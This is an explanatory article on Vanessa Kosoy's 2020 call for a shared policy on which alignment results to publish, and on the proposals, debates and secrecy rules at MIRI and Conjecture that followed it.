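# Vanessa Kosoy's call for an AI infohazard policy among alignment researchers

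## What did Kosoy ask alignment researchers to agree on?

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy asked alignment researchers to settle on common guidelines for which results to publish and what to do with the rest. She made the request in a short post called "Needed: AI infohazard policy", which *Information Hazards*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, dates to 21 September 2020. AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, but findings that explain how a system learns and plans may also help engineers build one that learns faster and plans better. People in the field call such a boost to what AI systems can do a capabilities externality.

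Kosoy came to alignment from a career in software, mostly in computer vision. Her forum profile now lists her as research lead at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, and as a PhD student at the Technion. Her programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, uses the mathematics of learning algorithms to build a theory of agents, meaning systems that have goals, learn models of the world and plan with them. She hopes to prove, under stated assumptions, that a given design is safe. But *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her later funding proposal, also includes aims that would interest people with no concern for safety, so the problem she raised in her post applied partly to her own work. One aim is to explain how algorithms could need exponentially less data and computation, which might yield competitors to today's deep learning. Another is to give a formal account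 of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design.

"Infohazard" is short for information hazard, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in a 2011 paper. He meant the risk that arises from spreading, or potentially spreading, true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. His typology ranges from film spoilers to weapons. *What are information hazards?*, a 2020 forum post by the user MichaelA, quotes its first two entries, data hazards and idea hazards. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which is mostly what alignment theory produces. For example, the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be enough for a capable developer, who can work out the details.

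In the debate over Kosoy's call, "infohazard" usually means, more narrowly, a finding that would speed up dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told people in the title of a July 2022 post to stop using the word for "collectively destructive info". Some forum writers now use "exfohazard" for information that harms the world if it spreads, and keep "infohazard" for information that harms the person who learns it.

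### The debate about misuse

In 2020 most of the discussion about whether to publish AI research concerned misuse by outsiders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) dates the start of this discussion to February 2019, when the company OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the trained weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) of its larger versions. OpenAI feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news. It released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security, where someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker first and the public later.

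The critics also used arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. A team at the University of Washington released Grover, a model designed to write disinformation, arguing that defenders need to study the attack.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that reasoning borrowed from computer security carries over to AI. Publication helps attackers most when they are in what the two call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. It helps defenders much only where a fix exists and people can adopt it. Software flaws often meet that condition, since a maker can write a patch in weeks and send it out automatically. AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. For example, criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no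 patch can remove the habit of recognising people by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would help attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of AI cases.

Kosoy's argument does not depend on anyone meaning harm. She worried that AI developers would use alignment results in their ordinary work of building more powerful systems, and would end up with one they could not control. In a later interview with Will Petillo, she explained more fully that enough brute-force optimisation will eventually produce highly capable agents, as evolution did, while nothing comparable pulls those agents towards human values, a point she credited to Nate Soares. If so, a finding that speeds up the search for capable agents leaves less time to solve the harder problem of aligning them. She also thought companies such as OpenAI were "wildly overconfident" that they could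 solve problems as they arose. In *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, a post from December 2023, she described their kind of approach as a loop in which developers find an advance in capability by any means, including trial and error, then look for a way to align it, test it, and repeat. Published insights directly help developers with the first step.

Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a similar case in an appendix on unintended harms. They suggest that their framework still works if users who are careless, or who rank safety below other goals, replace the attackers. One difference is that the defect is then in the technology, so a researcher could delay publication until someone fixes it. For Kosoy's problem, the fix is solving alignment, so it isn't clear when such a delay would end.

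### What she proposed to discuss

Kosoy opened by asking which results researchers should publish and what they should do with the rest. She thought it unreasonable to expect each researcher to answer alone, because the judgement takes technical knowledge of AI and some knowledge of how progress works, as far as anyone can learn this from the historical record or by other means. Organisations working on AI risk might have their own rules, but as far as she knew, they did not share them or discuss them with one another, except perhaps in private.

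Her other reason for wanting a common policy was coordination. Each group might act reasonably in isolation, yet the field could still end up in a bad Nash equilibrium, where no group can do better by changing only its own choice. She gave no example, but a simple one with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Two alignment groups independently find the same result. If either publishes, developers use it and both groups lose 3 points each because the world becomes more dangerous. A group that publishes gains 1 point from feedback and reputation.

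| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: −2 |
| **A publishes** | A: −2, B: −3 | A: −2, B: −2 |

If A expects B to withhold, A does best by withholding too. If A expects B to publish, the harm will happen anyway, so A does better to publish and gain its point. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both withhold and one in which both publish. Both groups prefer the first, but neither can move them there from the second by changing only its own policy. In this case a shared guideline would need no penalties. It would only have to make each group confident that the other would withhold. Shevlane and Dafoe reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, telling researchers to disregard the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

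Two groups can also have the opposite problem, each withholding safety work that would be valuable only if combined with the other's.

A commenter in the thread raised a further difficulty, the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each release something, it gets released if even one of them misjudges the danger. Suppose ten people hold the same harmful result and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the result gets out about 65% of the time.

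Asking for advice helps a good deal. If each of the ten must first convince a separate adviser who errs independently and just as often, the chance of a wrong release falls to 1% per person and a little under 10% for the group. The real gain would be smaller, because colleagues share assumptions and tend to make the same mistakes. Giving all ten a veto isn't safe either, because a single nervous person could then block the release of a harmless result.

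Kosoy listed four considerations for a policy. The first is that a result that shortens timelines, the estimates of how long it will be until artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks), may still be good to publish if it improves the odds of a good outcome. For example, a theorem that brought AGI a year closer could be worth publishing if it also made the first such system much more likely to be safe. Anyone applying the policy therefore has to estimate how much a result would speed up AGI and how much it would improve the likely outcome, and compare the two.

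Kosoy also proposed that researchers should usually not start work they would have to hide. She allowed exceptions because the implications sometimes become clear only later, and dangerous knowledge sometimes does more good than harm if it stays contained. These exceptions are why she needed her second opening question. A rule about choosing projects would be enough if people could always foresee what they would find.

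Kosoy's most far-reaching consideration was timing. In what she called the midgame, no single group is likely to reach safe AGI alone, so it is a broad collective effort, and she expected researchers to publish most results. In the endgame, one group might manage it alone, and the incentives for secrecy grow stronger. She did not say how anyone would recognise the change. Several groups could each decide that the endgame had come and that they were the ones to finish it, and they would then stop sharing when their choices affected one another most.

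Her last consideration was that a policy must cover extreme situations, even rare ones, because they may have especially large consequences.

Kosoy then listed questions that a finished policy would have to answer. What criteria should decide whether to publish a result? Where can a researcher go for advice on that decision? If a result is potentially dangerous, should its discoverer share it within a narrow circle, and if so which one? Or should they run experiments in secret, and of what kind? Getting advice is awkward in practice because the researcher has to reveal the secret to someone.

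Kosoy's mention of secret experiments led her to discuss precautions for testing new AI algorithms, which she considered an important topic in its own right. Some precautions would be technical, such as restricting the test to particular types of datasets or environments, or limiting computing power. Others would be procedural, such as rules on whom to consult and who decides. She expected several tiers of precaution, with guidelines to help researchers estimate a new algorithm's potential and choose the matching tier. The scheme depends heavily on that estimate, which researchers would have to make before running the test that would reveal most about the algorithm.

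Kosoy said that she did not presume to have good answers to these questions and wanted to foster debate. If it produced no consensus, she would settle for a reasonable spectrum of possible policies. Several commenters suggested specific decision rules, while others disputed what sort of thing she was asking for.

### Whose policy, and how binding?

One commenter objected that the people affected by guidelines need to be involved in writing them, and that rules pushed from outside make researchers defensive about their work. The commenter also linked to existing literature on dangerous knowledge in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons research, and to forum posts that were already applying it to AI. Kosoy replied that by "the community" she had meant alignment researchers, so the rules wouldn't come from outside. She thought the links looked useful but, from a skim, didn't seem to offer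 concrete guidelines and procedures.

The commenter was not satisfied, and argued that individuals and organisations would have to make their own decisions, but alongside a much broader discussion. The commenter thought it unwise for the AI safety community to draw up semi-public guidelines on what to withhold without the wider machine-learning community, whose work was a large part of the subject. Kosoy replied that she wanted guidelines for her own research and presumably for that of other alignment researchers. She said that the wider AI community did not share her assumptions about risk, that she believed most of what it did was actively harmful, and that she was mostly uninterested in its input. She was worried about the AI community rather than the general public, and wrote, "It is from them that I want to withhold things." She considered winning that community over a different challenge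 and a job for other people.

Kosoy and the commenter were partly answering different questions. Shevlane and Dafoe give the commenter some support, since they say that disclosure policies will need a legitimate process for setting norms. But they were writing about norms for a whole field, while Kosoy wanted a rule she could apply to her own papers. It would also be hard to ask people to help design a policy for keeping information from them. Her narrower policy is still limited by what others publish. In the two-group example, machine-learning researchers may find the same result, and they will publish it if they do. Coordination between the alignment groups would then only delay the harm, and the value of secrecy would depend on how long the machine-learning researchers took.

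The other dispute was about the word "policy". A commenter who had been "winging it" with their own posts welcomed the idea but preferred "guidance, options, and resources". The forum's moderators could enforce a policy on their own site, but authors who disagreed would publish elsewhere, so researchers had to trust each other. The thread also produced a modest version of those resources, a page of tools and articles with a list of trusted people willing to give feedback in confidence.

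Kosoy agreed that nobody could enforce the policy and said it would be entirely voluntary. At most, she imagined "soft enforcement", in which researchers who pledged to follow the policy would earn somewhat more trust, and those trusted enough would presumably get access to some unpublished knowledge and take part in decisions about it. Even then, the rules would leave room for interpretation and personal judgement.

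The reward for keeping secrets is access to other members' secrets. This is an incentive only if the group has unpublished work worth seeing and members can tell when someone has broken the pledge. Breaches are hard to detect because a leaked theorem looks much like one that somebody else discovered. The arrangement also means more people know each dangerous result, which worsens the unilateralist's curse.

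### Her own practice

In 2022, Kosoy and others gave feedback on the internal infohazard policy of the alignment company Conjecture. In her interview with Petillo, she applies a rule of her own. The interview is undated, but in it she mentions a reading list that she posted on 9 November 2023 and a forthcoming paper on bandit problems (a simple kind of learning task) that seems to be the one she announced on 10 May 2024, so the interview probably took place between those dates.

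Petillo suggested that developers would eventually add something like reinforcement learning (training by reward) to language models that mainly imitate people. Kosoy agreed and started to name an alternative, then stopped. She told him she did not want to speculate too much about what would make AI more powerful because "it's not good information to have out there". Petillo said "fair enough" and changed the subject.

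She held back a guess there, with no theorem or experiment behind it, so her threshold for withholding this kind of remark was low. In most other respects she worked in the open. She was about to publish the bandit paper, described her research plans at length, and told listeners where to read more. At the time, she thought AI capable of threatening human survival was still multiple decades away. Her scheme would presumably place the conversation in the midgame, when researchers should publish most results.

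The line she drew was not sharp. Later in the same interview, she readily speculated that deep learning works as well as it does because the real world is made of parts and its processes separate by scale in space and time. A good theory of why deep learning works could help someone design better algorithms, as she acknowledges in her own funding proposal.

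## How could a researcher decide whether to publish a result?

A commenter on Kosoy's post proposed the most exact rule in the thread, based on the assumption that alignment and capabilities progress each have an unknown threshold. People will know how to make powerful AI safe by the time they can build it only if alignment reaches its threshold first. The commenter concluded that a researcher with a small result should publish it only if its ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress is higher than that of all future research combined. That overall ratio is low because it includes work on better chips, which counts as capabilities research here.

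A version of the model from a later forum discussion makes the reasoning explicit. Suppose someone builds AGI once the world has produced C more units of capabilities, and the rest of the world produces R units of alignment for each of them. Without the new result, the world gains RC units of alignment before AGI arrives. The result itself adds a units of alignment and c units of capabilities. The rest of the world then has time for only C − c units of capabilities, and for the R(C − c) units of alignment that come with them. The new total is

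a + R(C − c) = RC + (a − Rc),

which is higher than before if a/c is greater than R. For example, if R is 0.1, a result that adds 10 units of alignment and 90 of capabilities leaves the world one unit better off. It supplies 10 units and costs the 9 that others would have produced in the time it removed.

One extra unit changes the outcome only if the race is very close. The commenter therefore assumed that each result is small and that the thresholds are so uncertain that nobody can rule out a close race. The model also works only if units of alignment are interchangeable, regardless of who produces them or what they are about. Finally, the rest of the world must continue at the same ratio whatever the researcher does.

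### When the ratio rule fails

A commenter in the thread showed that the rule can go wrong for someone who publishes year after year, if they compare each result only with the rest of the world. In an invented example, a researcher produces one result a year for ten years, of which nine are very good and one is mediocre.

| | Alignment | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the world, ten years | 100 | 1,000 | 0.100 |
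| Nine good results | 90 | 180 | 0.500 |
| Tenth result | 10 | 90 | 0.111 |
| Everything except the tenth | 190 | 1,180 | 0.161 |
| Everything | 200 | 1,270 | 0.157 |

The tenth result has a higher ratio than the rest of the world, so under the simple rule the researcher should publish it. But publishing it lowers the overall ratio from 0.161 to 0.157.

Publishing the mediocre result does harm because it leaves less time for the researcher's own future work. In an ordinary year, the rest of the world produces 10 units of alignment and 100 of capabilities, and the researcher adds 10 and 20, for a total of 20 and 120. If the result comes early, its 90 units of capabilities bring AGI forward by nine months. Everyone's work in those nine months would have produced 15 units of alignment, but the result supplies only 10. If the researcher were about to retire, only the rest of the world's work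 would be lost, and publishing would gain one unit of alignment, as calculated earlier, even though the ten-year ratio would still fall.

The original wording, "all future research", arguably covers this, since it includes the researcher's own. The reply's author noted that including it creates a confusing self-reference, because the decision to publish depends on an average that depends on what the researcher publishes. The researcher must also forecast their own productivity. With these numbers, they should withhold the mediocre result if they expect to produce more than one good result every seven years.

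The same commenter then dropped the assumption that the rest of the world's output is predictable. In the original model, a result with exactly the average ratio does neither good nor harm, because it only makes the same outcome arrive sooner. This changes if research progresses as a random walk, in which each step is partly luck. Suppose 100 steps remain before AGI, and each yields 1 unit of alignment on average with a standard deviation of 1. The expected total is 100, with a standard deviation of 10. If safety requires 115 units, the chance of reaching it is about 7%. Now suppose someone publishes an average result that replaces 36 of those steps. The expected total is still 100, but with only 64 uncertain steps left, the standard deviation falls to 8 and the chance of success to about 3%. Reaching 115 units takes good luck, and the result leaves fewer steps in which it could occur. If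 safety required only 85 units, the same result would help, because bad luck would be less likely to bring the total below 85.

A result may beat the average ratio of alignment to capabilities progress and still fall short of what safety requires. If safety requires one unit of alignment for every five of capabilities and the world is producing one for every ten, a result that offers one for every nine helps only slightly. A participant in the later discussion preferred a stricter test, under which a result should solve a larger share of the remaining alignment problem than of the remaining capabilities problem. If all research passed that test, the alignment problem would be solved first. But most research won't pass, and a researcher who applies the test when others don't will sometimes withhold work that would have helped a little.

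*A note about differential technological development*, a forum post, disputes the assumption that units of alignment are interchangeable. Its author distinguishes alignment research that many people can do at once from research that must proceed in sequence because each new concept depends on the last. Suppose the sequential part needs 25 years and AGI is 26 years away. A result that brings AGI two years closer is then fatal, even if it completes 900 researcher-years of the other kind. Someone applying the ratio rule could easily judge that trade worthwhile. The argument depends on how much sequential work remains, which the author infers partly from the history of mathematics and physics, where new concepts have sometimes had to wait for a new generation. A researcher who uses a single ratio assumes that alignment isn't like that, though nobody knows whether it is.

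### Scoring how dangerous a result is

Another proposal in the thread, which avoids totals, is to keep an evolving model of which ingredients are still missing for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world on the scale of an industrial revolution. A researcher would then rate a result on three scales, from least to most dangerous.

| Scale | Steps, in rising order of danger |
|---|---|
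| Progress towards a missing ingredient | Helps, but is plainly not enough; may or may not be enough; could well supply the whole ingredient |
| Practicality | Abstract idea; impractical method; practical method |
| Surprise | Synthesis of ideas in the field; improvement on an idea in the field; application of an idea from outside the field; completely out of the blue |

Suppose learning from very little data is on the model's list of missing ingredients. A researcher uses a technique from statistical physics to prove that an agent can learn how its surroundings work from a hundredth of the usual data. The proof covers only some kinds of environment and might or might not extend to the rest, so the result gets the middle rating for progress. It includes an algorithm, but the algorithm's running time grows exponentially, so it counts as an impractical method. The result gets the third of four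 ratings for surprise because the technique came from outside the field.

The proposal leaves open which ratings should stop publication and whether a low rating on one scale can offset a high one on another. The ratings can also change after the paper is out. If a colleague finds a fast approximation to the algorithm a month later, the method becomes practical, and anyone who has read the paper could have found the same approximation. A careful researcher would therefore have to rate the likely next steps as well as the result.

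The surprise scale makes sense if the harm from publishing is how much sooner AGI arrives. *A note about differential technological development* observes that someone else will probably have a mainstream idea within months or a few years, while unusual research is less likely to shorten timelines but could shorten them a lot. Withholding the borrowed technique might delay its use by years, whereas withholding a routine improvement would achieve little. The scales cover only the danger, though. Kosoy wanted to allow for results that speed up AI but still improve the likely outcome, so a researcher would need to estimate the benefit to alignment separately.

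A more awkward flaw, which the scale's author admitted, is that the model of missing ingredients may itself be an infohazard. Developers could use a good list to decide what to work on. Keeping the guidelines secret would protect the list but make the guidelines much harder to debate and spread. Researchers could publish the scales and keep their lists private, but two people with different lists might then rate the same result differently without finding out why. A new result might also change the list, in which case the researcher would be rating it against an outdated model.

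A participant in a later discussion took the idea to its logical extreme. Ideally, they said, a researcher would work out the entire path to AGI without telling anyone or writing it down, and then publish nothing that lies on that path. They conceded that working out the path would be difficult.

### Judging each case

The danger scale was a reply to a commenter who doubted that a comprehensive policy could work at all. Writing one would require foreseeing every relevant kind of result and deciding what to do with it, and new insights are by definition hard to foresee. The commenter thought that a researcher who looks closely at the details of a result will do better than one who follows a rule written beforehand. The person who proposed the scale agreed that nothing could replace this judgement, but thought guidelines could still direct it to the right considerations.

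The sceptic's main example was a dispute over the hydrogen bomb. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on the Teller–Ulam design, the central idea behind the weapon. In *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, Wilson (2021) describes Morland as a journalist and activist with little training in physics. Morland worked from interviews with weapons scientists and from encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had come up with the design with Stanislaw Ulam.

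A draft reached the Department of Energy, which asked the magazine not to publish and then went to court. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and argued that such information was secret even if Morland had worked it out from public sources. By The Progressive's own account, a federal court issued a restraining order on 9 March. The case weakened as it emerged that some of the supposed secrets had appeared in a students' encyclopedia a few years earlier, and the government eventually dropped it. The magazine printed the article unaltered in November.

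The sceptic took this as evidence of the Streisand effect, where trying to hide something draws attention to it. The department did not normally comment on leaked secrets, so when it sued, people inferred that Morland had got at least part of the design right. The sceptic concluded that a secret is safest when nobody suspects it exists. Another lesson, from the students' encyclopedia, was that people in a large organisation remember different versions of what is secret, and things get out through silly channels.

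The history supports the lesson about leaks better than the one about attention. Morland had set out to expose the secret and had a magazine ready to print it, so the lawsuit did not cause the disclosure, though it made the article famous and seemed to confirm it. Morland later wrote that most people who remember the case without having read the article think he published instructions for building a bomb in a garage. The attention seems to have spread that mistake more widely than the design. According to a review of his book in The Christian Science Monitor, the armed forces of the Soviet Union, China, Britain and France already had the secret, so the countries best placed to use the design had little to learn from him.

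An AI result that became equally famous might do more harm. The sceptic pointed out that the basic theory of nuclear weapons is fairly simple and the hardware is hard to build, while in AI the hard part is knowing what to do. This contrast is weaker for today's largest systems, which need enormous computing power, but it still holds for a new algorithm, because a company that already has the computers can try it the week it comes out.

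The sceptic's firmest advice for doubtful cases was to talk to several senior colleagues before publishing. Consultation reduces the unilateralist's curse, because the most careless organisation, rather than the most careless individual, then determines what gets out. But it also gives organisations that don't trust one another's standards a reason to keep their work to themselves, including work that would help with safety. The sceptic wanted more thought on standards between organisations but did not offer any.

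The Morland case also tests this advice, because senior people disagreed. Morland recalls in his introduction to *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* that the judge cited an affidavit in favour of censorship from Hans Bethe, one of the century's most eminent physicists. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory, became the magazine's star witness. An author who had consulted only one of them would have got a confident answer from either. Asking several people would at least have revealed the disagreement, but the author would still have needed a rule for what to do about it.

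### Publishing quietly

The sceptic also argued that researchers have more than two options. Many papers are neither secret nor well known, with perhaps five citations, and a researcher might aim for that on purpose. They could publish normally without advertising the work, or post it under a pseudonym and leave it off their organisation's list of research. Collaborators could still read and discuss it. Someone pointed out that OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was already a similar compromise, though OpenAI announced it publicly.

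Quiet publication relies on insights being hard to find for people who don't know where to look. The sceptic cited the long gap between the first papers on neural networks and backpropagation, the method that made training many-layered networks practical. They also said that three well-chosen sentences from a time traveller would have saved them months of work on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty. If a paper is only one step from something dangerous, most readers won't take that step unless somebody tells them it is there. The chance that someone takes it rises with the number of people working on the topic. The sceptic therefore suggested keeping that number small enough to befriend them all, so that anyone who finds the dangerous step might mention it before publishing.

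One reply warned that a new method for comparing writing styles could reveal who wrote many pseudonymous papers at once. The Streisand effect would follow, because anyone looking for dangerous ideas would know which papers an alignment group had tried to distance itself from. An ordinary paper published without publicity doesn't carry that risk, because its author hasn't hidden anything.

In a later forum post, another alignment researcher argued that theorists can generally rely on obscurity. By default, almost nobody reads a theoretical paper, and fewer still try to use it, because most ideas fail in practice and the rest take months of work. Developers notice impressive demonstrations and famous names, so theorists who avoid both can mostly write freely, provided the work does not directly advance capabilities. If it does, the researcher would keep it private, because even a handful of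 readers is too many. Protection against spies is necessary only if a government agency might be paying attention and could use the result immediately for a very large gain.

This rule is easier to apply than a ratio, since a researcher can often tell whether a result is ready to use. But it commits them to staying obscure, because a later success would send readers back to the earlier papers. Critics also objected that the reader to worry about is a pioneer trying to build a new kind of AI, rather than the average reader, because a pioneer already knows roughly which piece is missing and will search obscure literature for it. The author largely accepted this. Another critic worried that a researcher might publish harmless-looking pieces for years and recognise the danger only when the last one fell into place, with 95% of the insight already public. The author guessed that publishing that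 much would shorten the time until an outsider used the idea by only about 10%, though neither side had data.

The assumption that nobody can read everything has also weakened over time. The sceptic in Kosoy's thread was reassured by a roommate's remark that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, receives more papers than anyone could read before the next one. A developer can now have a language model search them all, but must still give it some idea of what to look for. A pioneer who knows roughly which piece is missing could do that.

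### What anyone can measure

Researchers can measure part of a result's effect on capabilities. If the result includes a working algorithm, its discoverer can test how much less data or computing power it needs to match existing methods. For this reason, the researcher who defended obscurity suggested keeping a worrying idea secret just long enough to try it on a limited problem. The test helps little with a theorem that has no algorithm, or with an algorithm that becomes important only when someone combines it with another.

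Alignment has no comparable unit. A participant in the later discussion asked what to picture when comparing a result's use for alignment with its use for capabilities, and nobody gave a definite answer. Small errors in the estimate could change the decision. In the worked example, the tenth result passes the simple rule with 10 units of alignment but would fail it with 8, and no one can estimate a theorem's alignment value to within 20%. The world's overall ratio is even harder to estimate, because someone would have to score every future paper and every improvement in chips.

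A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* pointed out that most of the ways a result might help alignment have not happened yet. People can therefore argue themselves into almost any conclusion, and they will tend to conclude that their own work does more good than harm. The danger scale is open to the same bias, because "may or may not be enough" can describe many different cases, and unaided judgement is even more open to it.

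Procedures are easier to check because a group can verify whether a researcher consulted three people before publishing, whether those people worked on the project, and whether they agreed. The group could also ask each adviser to rate the result on the danger scale before they confer. If one calls it a synthesis of familiar ideas and another has never seen anything like it, the researcher learns that their own rating is less certain than it seemed.

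## What secrecy rules have alignment groups and AI companies adopted?

When Kosoy published her call in September 2020, MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, had been withholding most of its new results for about two years. Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that research there would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

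MIRI had been cautious even before the new policy. Anna Salamon, a board member whom Soares quoted, recalled that it "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and it had no practical engineering use. Researchers had been worrying about the danger of an idea before they mentioned it to colleagues. Under the new policy, they could discuss it internally straight away and assess the danger only when somebody wanted to publish.

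Soares argued that nobody can tell early on what a piece of basic theory will lead to. Alignment theory might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, so that the user knows how large the rounding error can be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and Soares thought MIRI should spread work of that kind as widely as possible. Alignment theory might instead resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to discovering methods that can. It could take years to find out which comparison was right, so MIRI preferred to delay publishing.

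He added that this danger is smaller if AGI is close, because a new theory would have little time to influence how people build it. Kosoy expected the incentives for secrecy to grow in the endgame, but by this argument the case for hiding basic theory weakens as AGI approaches. MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, and Soares did not want to follow a course that was safe only if it arrived soon.

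Soares also expected secrecy to help researchers think, because many of them were reluctant to have ideas whose dangers they had not yet worked through. When MIRI held closed retreats, participants reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. Everyone understood that no idea would be shared outside the group, except perhaps after "some lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process". This evidence is weak because it consists of the researchers' own impressions, and because a closed retreat also frees people from wondering how their work will look to outsiders. Soares counted that freedom as a benefit too, and compared it to start-ups that work in stealth.

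Some of his reasons were practical and unrelated to danger. Explaining half-finished ideas takes time, and he thought few outsiders would gain much from them. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism before James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations, and most scientists could wait for the equations without losing much.

MIRI expected substantial drawbacks, including more difficulty recruiting and assessing researchers, less feedback, and less information for donors. Soares also acknowledged that late release gives others less time to build on a result and makes them more likely to duplicate the work in the meantime. He still expected the default to speed up research overall. More than four years later, a forum writer described the default as still in force, and outsiders had little published work from which to judge whether it had helped. Soares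 had explained the default but not who would approve a release or how much benefit would justify one, so another group could not simply copy the policy.

### Conjecture's procedure

Conjecture published a detailed procedure in 2022, the one on which Kosoy had given feedback. The company wanted others to hold it to its rules, and it hoped that organisations with similar rules would trust each other with unpublished work. The policy covers only information that would speed up the arrival of AGI, and it aims to prevent accidental leaks rather than to stop spies. Employees must presume that it would be dangerous to reveal any of the following:

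- code that trains neural networks faster
- a new technique that trains them faster
- a new and specific theory that leads to such techniques
- the fact that Conjecture has used a technique from the published literature to train networks faster
- the fact that Conjecture is interested in using such a technique

Conjecture included the last two items, even though anyone can read the published literature, because it feared that its interest would draw attention to techniques that others had overlooked. The sceptic in Kosoy's thread had the same worry about obscure papers.

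The policy has three levels of disclosure.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals, who may include outsiders | Everyone on the project and the infohazard coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Loosely defined groups, such as Conjecture and another alignment organisation | Everyone on the project must agree to make it public, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve |
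| Public | Anyone | Nothing, and Conjecture assumes that it can never take the information back |

Conjecture applies these levels to whole projects and code repositories where it can, because individual ideas are hard to track. Anyone may ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. Each secret or private project has an access document, which lists who knows about it and any details they may share more widely. Before sharing a secret with someone new, an employee must consult the project leader and give every current member a chance to object.

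Conjecture's coordinator knows every secret. The company gave this job to Connor Leahy, its head, and named three successors in order. He settles disputes over new members and can veto one whom everyone else accepts. He must also agree before anyone reclassifies an existing project as secret. The company was considering outside reviewers for publication, such as Yudkowsky and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, but had not yet confirmed any.

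Conjecture justified the restrictions by calculating the chance that everyone in a group keeps the company's secrets. If each of 30 people independently keeps them all with probability p, the probability that all 30 do is p³⁰. The last column below shows the corresponding probability for a group of five.

| Chance that one person keeps every secret | Chance that all 30 do | Chance that all 5 do |
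|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 95% |
| 95% | 21% | 77% |
| 90% | 4% | 59% |

If 30 people are each 95% reliable, dividing them into six groups of five, each with its own secret, gives each secret a 77% chance of staying safe. A careless person can reveal only one of the six secrets, except for the coordinator, who could reveal them all. The chance that nobody leaks anything is still 21%, the same as without the groups.

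The formula leaves out that shrinking the circle may make each member less reliable. Conjecture recognised that someone who feels isolated is more likely to break secrecy. Its employees were mostly young immigrants who did much of their socialising with colleagues, much of it by talking about work. The company considered adding a trusted friend to some projects for emotional support. The friend would know only the outlines, but would be another person who could leak.

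Conjecture's employees and interns signed non-disclosure agreements, and anyone who deliberately leaked a secret would lose their job immediately, however senior they were. The coordinator decided whether a leak was deliberate and had to show the others who knew the secret how he reached his decision. If he was the suspect, his first successor decided. Conjecture treated mistakes differently and encouraged people to report them quickly. An employer can enforce rules this way, but Kosoy could hope only for soft enforcement among researchers with no common employer. With other organisations, Conjecture also relied mostly on reputation, warning that a leaker's reputation would be "forever tarnished".

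The policy can prevent useful conversations. In one of its examples, an outside researcher having coffee with an employee mentions an exciting idea related to a secret project, and they may not get another chance to talk. The employee may listen but must not discuss the project, because getting permission takes time. Conjecture called this "a feature and not a bug". By contrast, employees can freely discuss an idea in a public project if it would help alignment and has only a very small chance of improving capabilities, unless they doubt their own estimate.

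Conjecture's policy answers some of the questions Kosoy listed. Researchers can get advice from the coordinator and the outside reviewers, and the access lists determine who may know a dangerous result, but there are no rules for testing a risky algorithm safely. The policy is much less clear about the criteria for publication. Its five examples all concern faster training, so they give little help with, for example, a theory of how agents plan. It recommends secrecy for any new technical or conceptual project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress", which would cover a great deal of alignment research, and it gives reviewers no standard for deciding when to release a result. Conjecture intended to write better guidelines after trying the policy for some months, and to review it every quarter.

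### Keeping other people's secrets

Researchers also exchange ideas with people who have signed no agreement, and they often disagree about what is dangerous. Thane Ruthenis proposed a rule for such conversations in a post that *Information Hazards* dates to 19 December 2023. If one alignment researcher tells another about a finding and fears that it would speed up dangerous AI, the listener should keep it quiet, even if the listener thinks it is trivial or wrong.

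Somebody's view of AI risk is roughly correct, the argument goes, but nobody knows whose, and most other researchers find it unconvincing. If everyone repeats whatever looks harmless to them, either the dangerous findings will eventually get out, or researchers will stop confiding in anyone who thinks differently and the field will split into groups that learn nothing from each other.

Taken literally, the rule would let a stranger forbid someone to mention birds by declaring them dangerous. Ruthenis therefore limited the duty to things that a researcher knows only because other alignment researchers told them. Anyone who already knew them, or who later finds them out through their own work, may discuss them freely. With this limit, telling a researcher something dangerous should not make them more likely to spread it.

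A commenter objected that the rule lets anyone who worries about research veto sharing it. In the commenter's example, Alice describes her research to someone, and Bob, who has nothing to do with it, can stop the listener from repeating it because he considers it dangerous. The commenter added that some people think everything is dangerous. Ruthenis replied that only the person who passed on the information can restrict it, which in this case is Alice.

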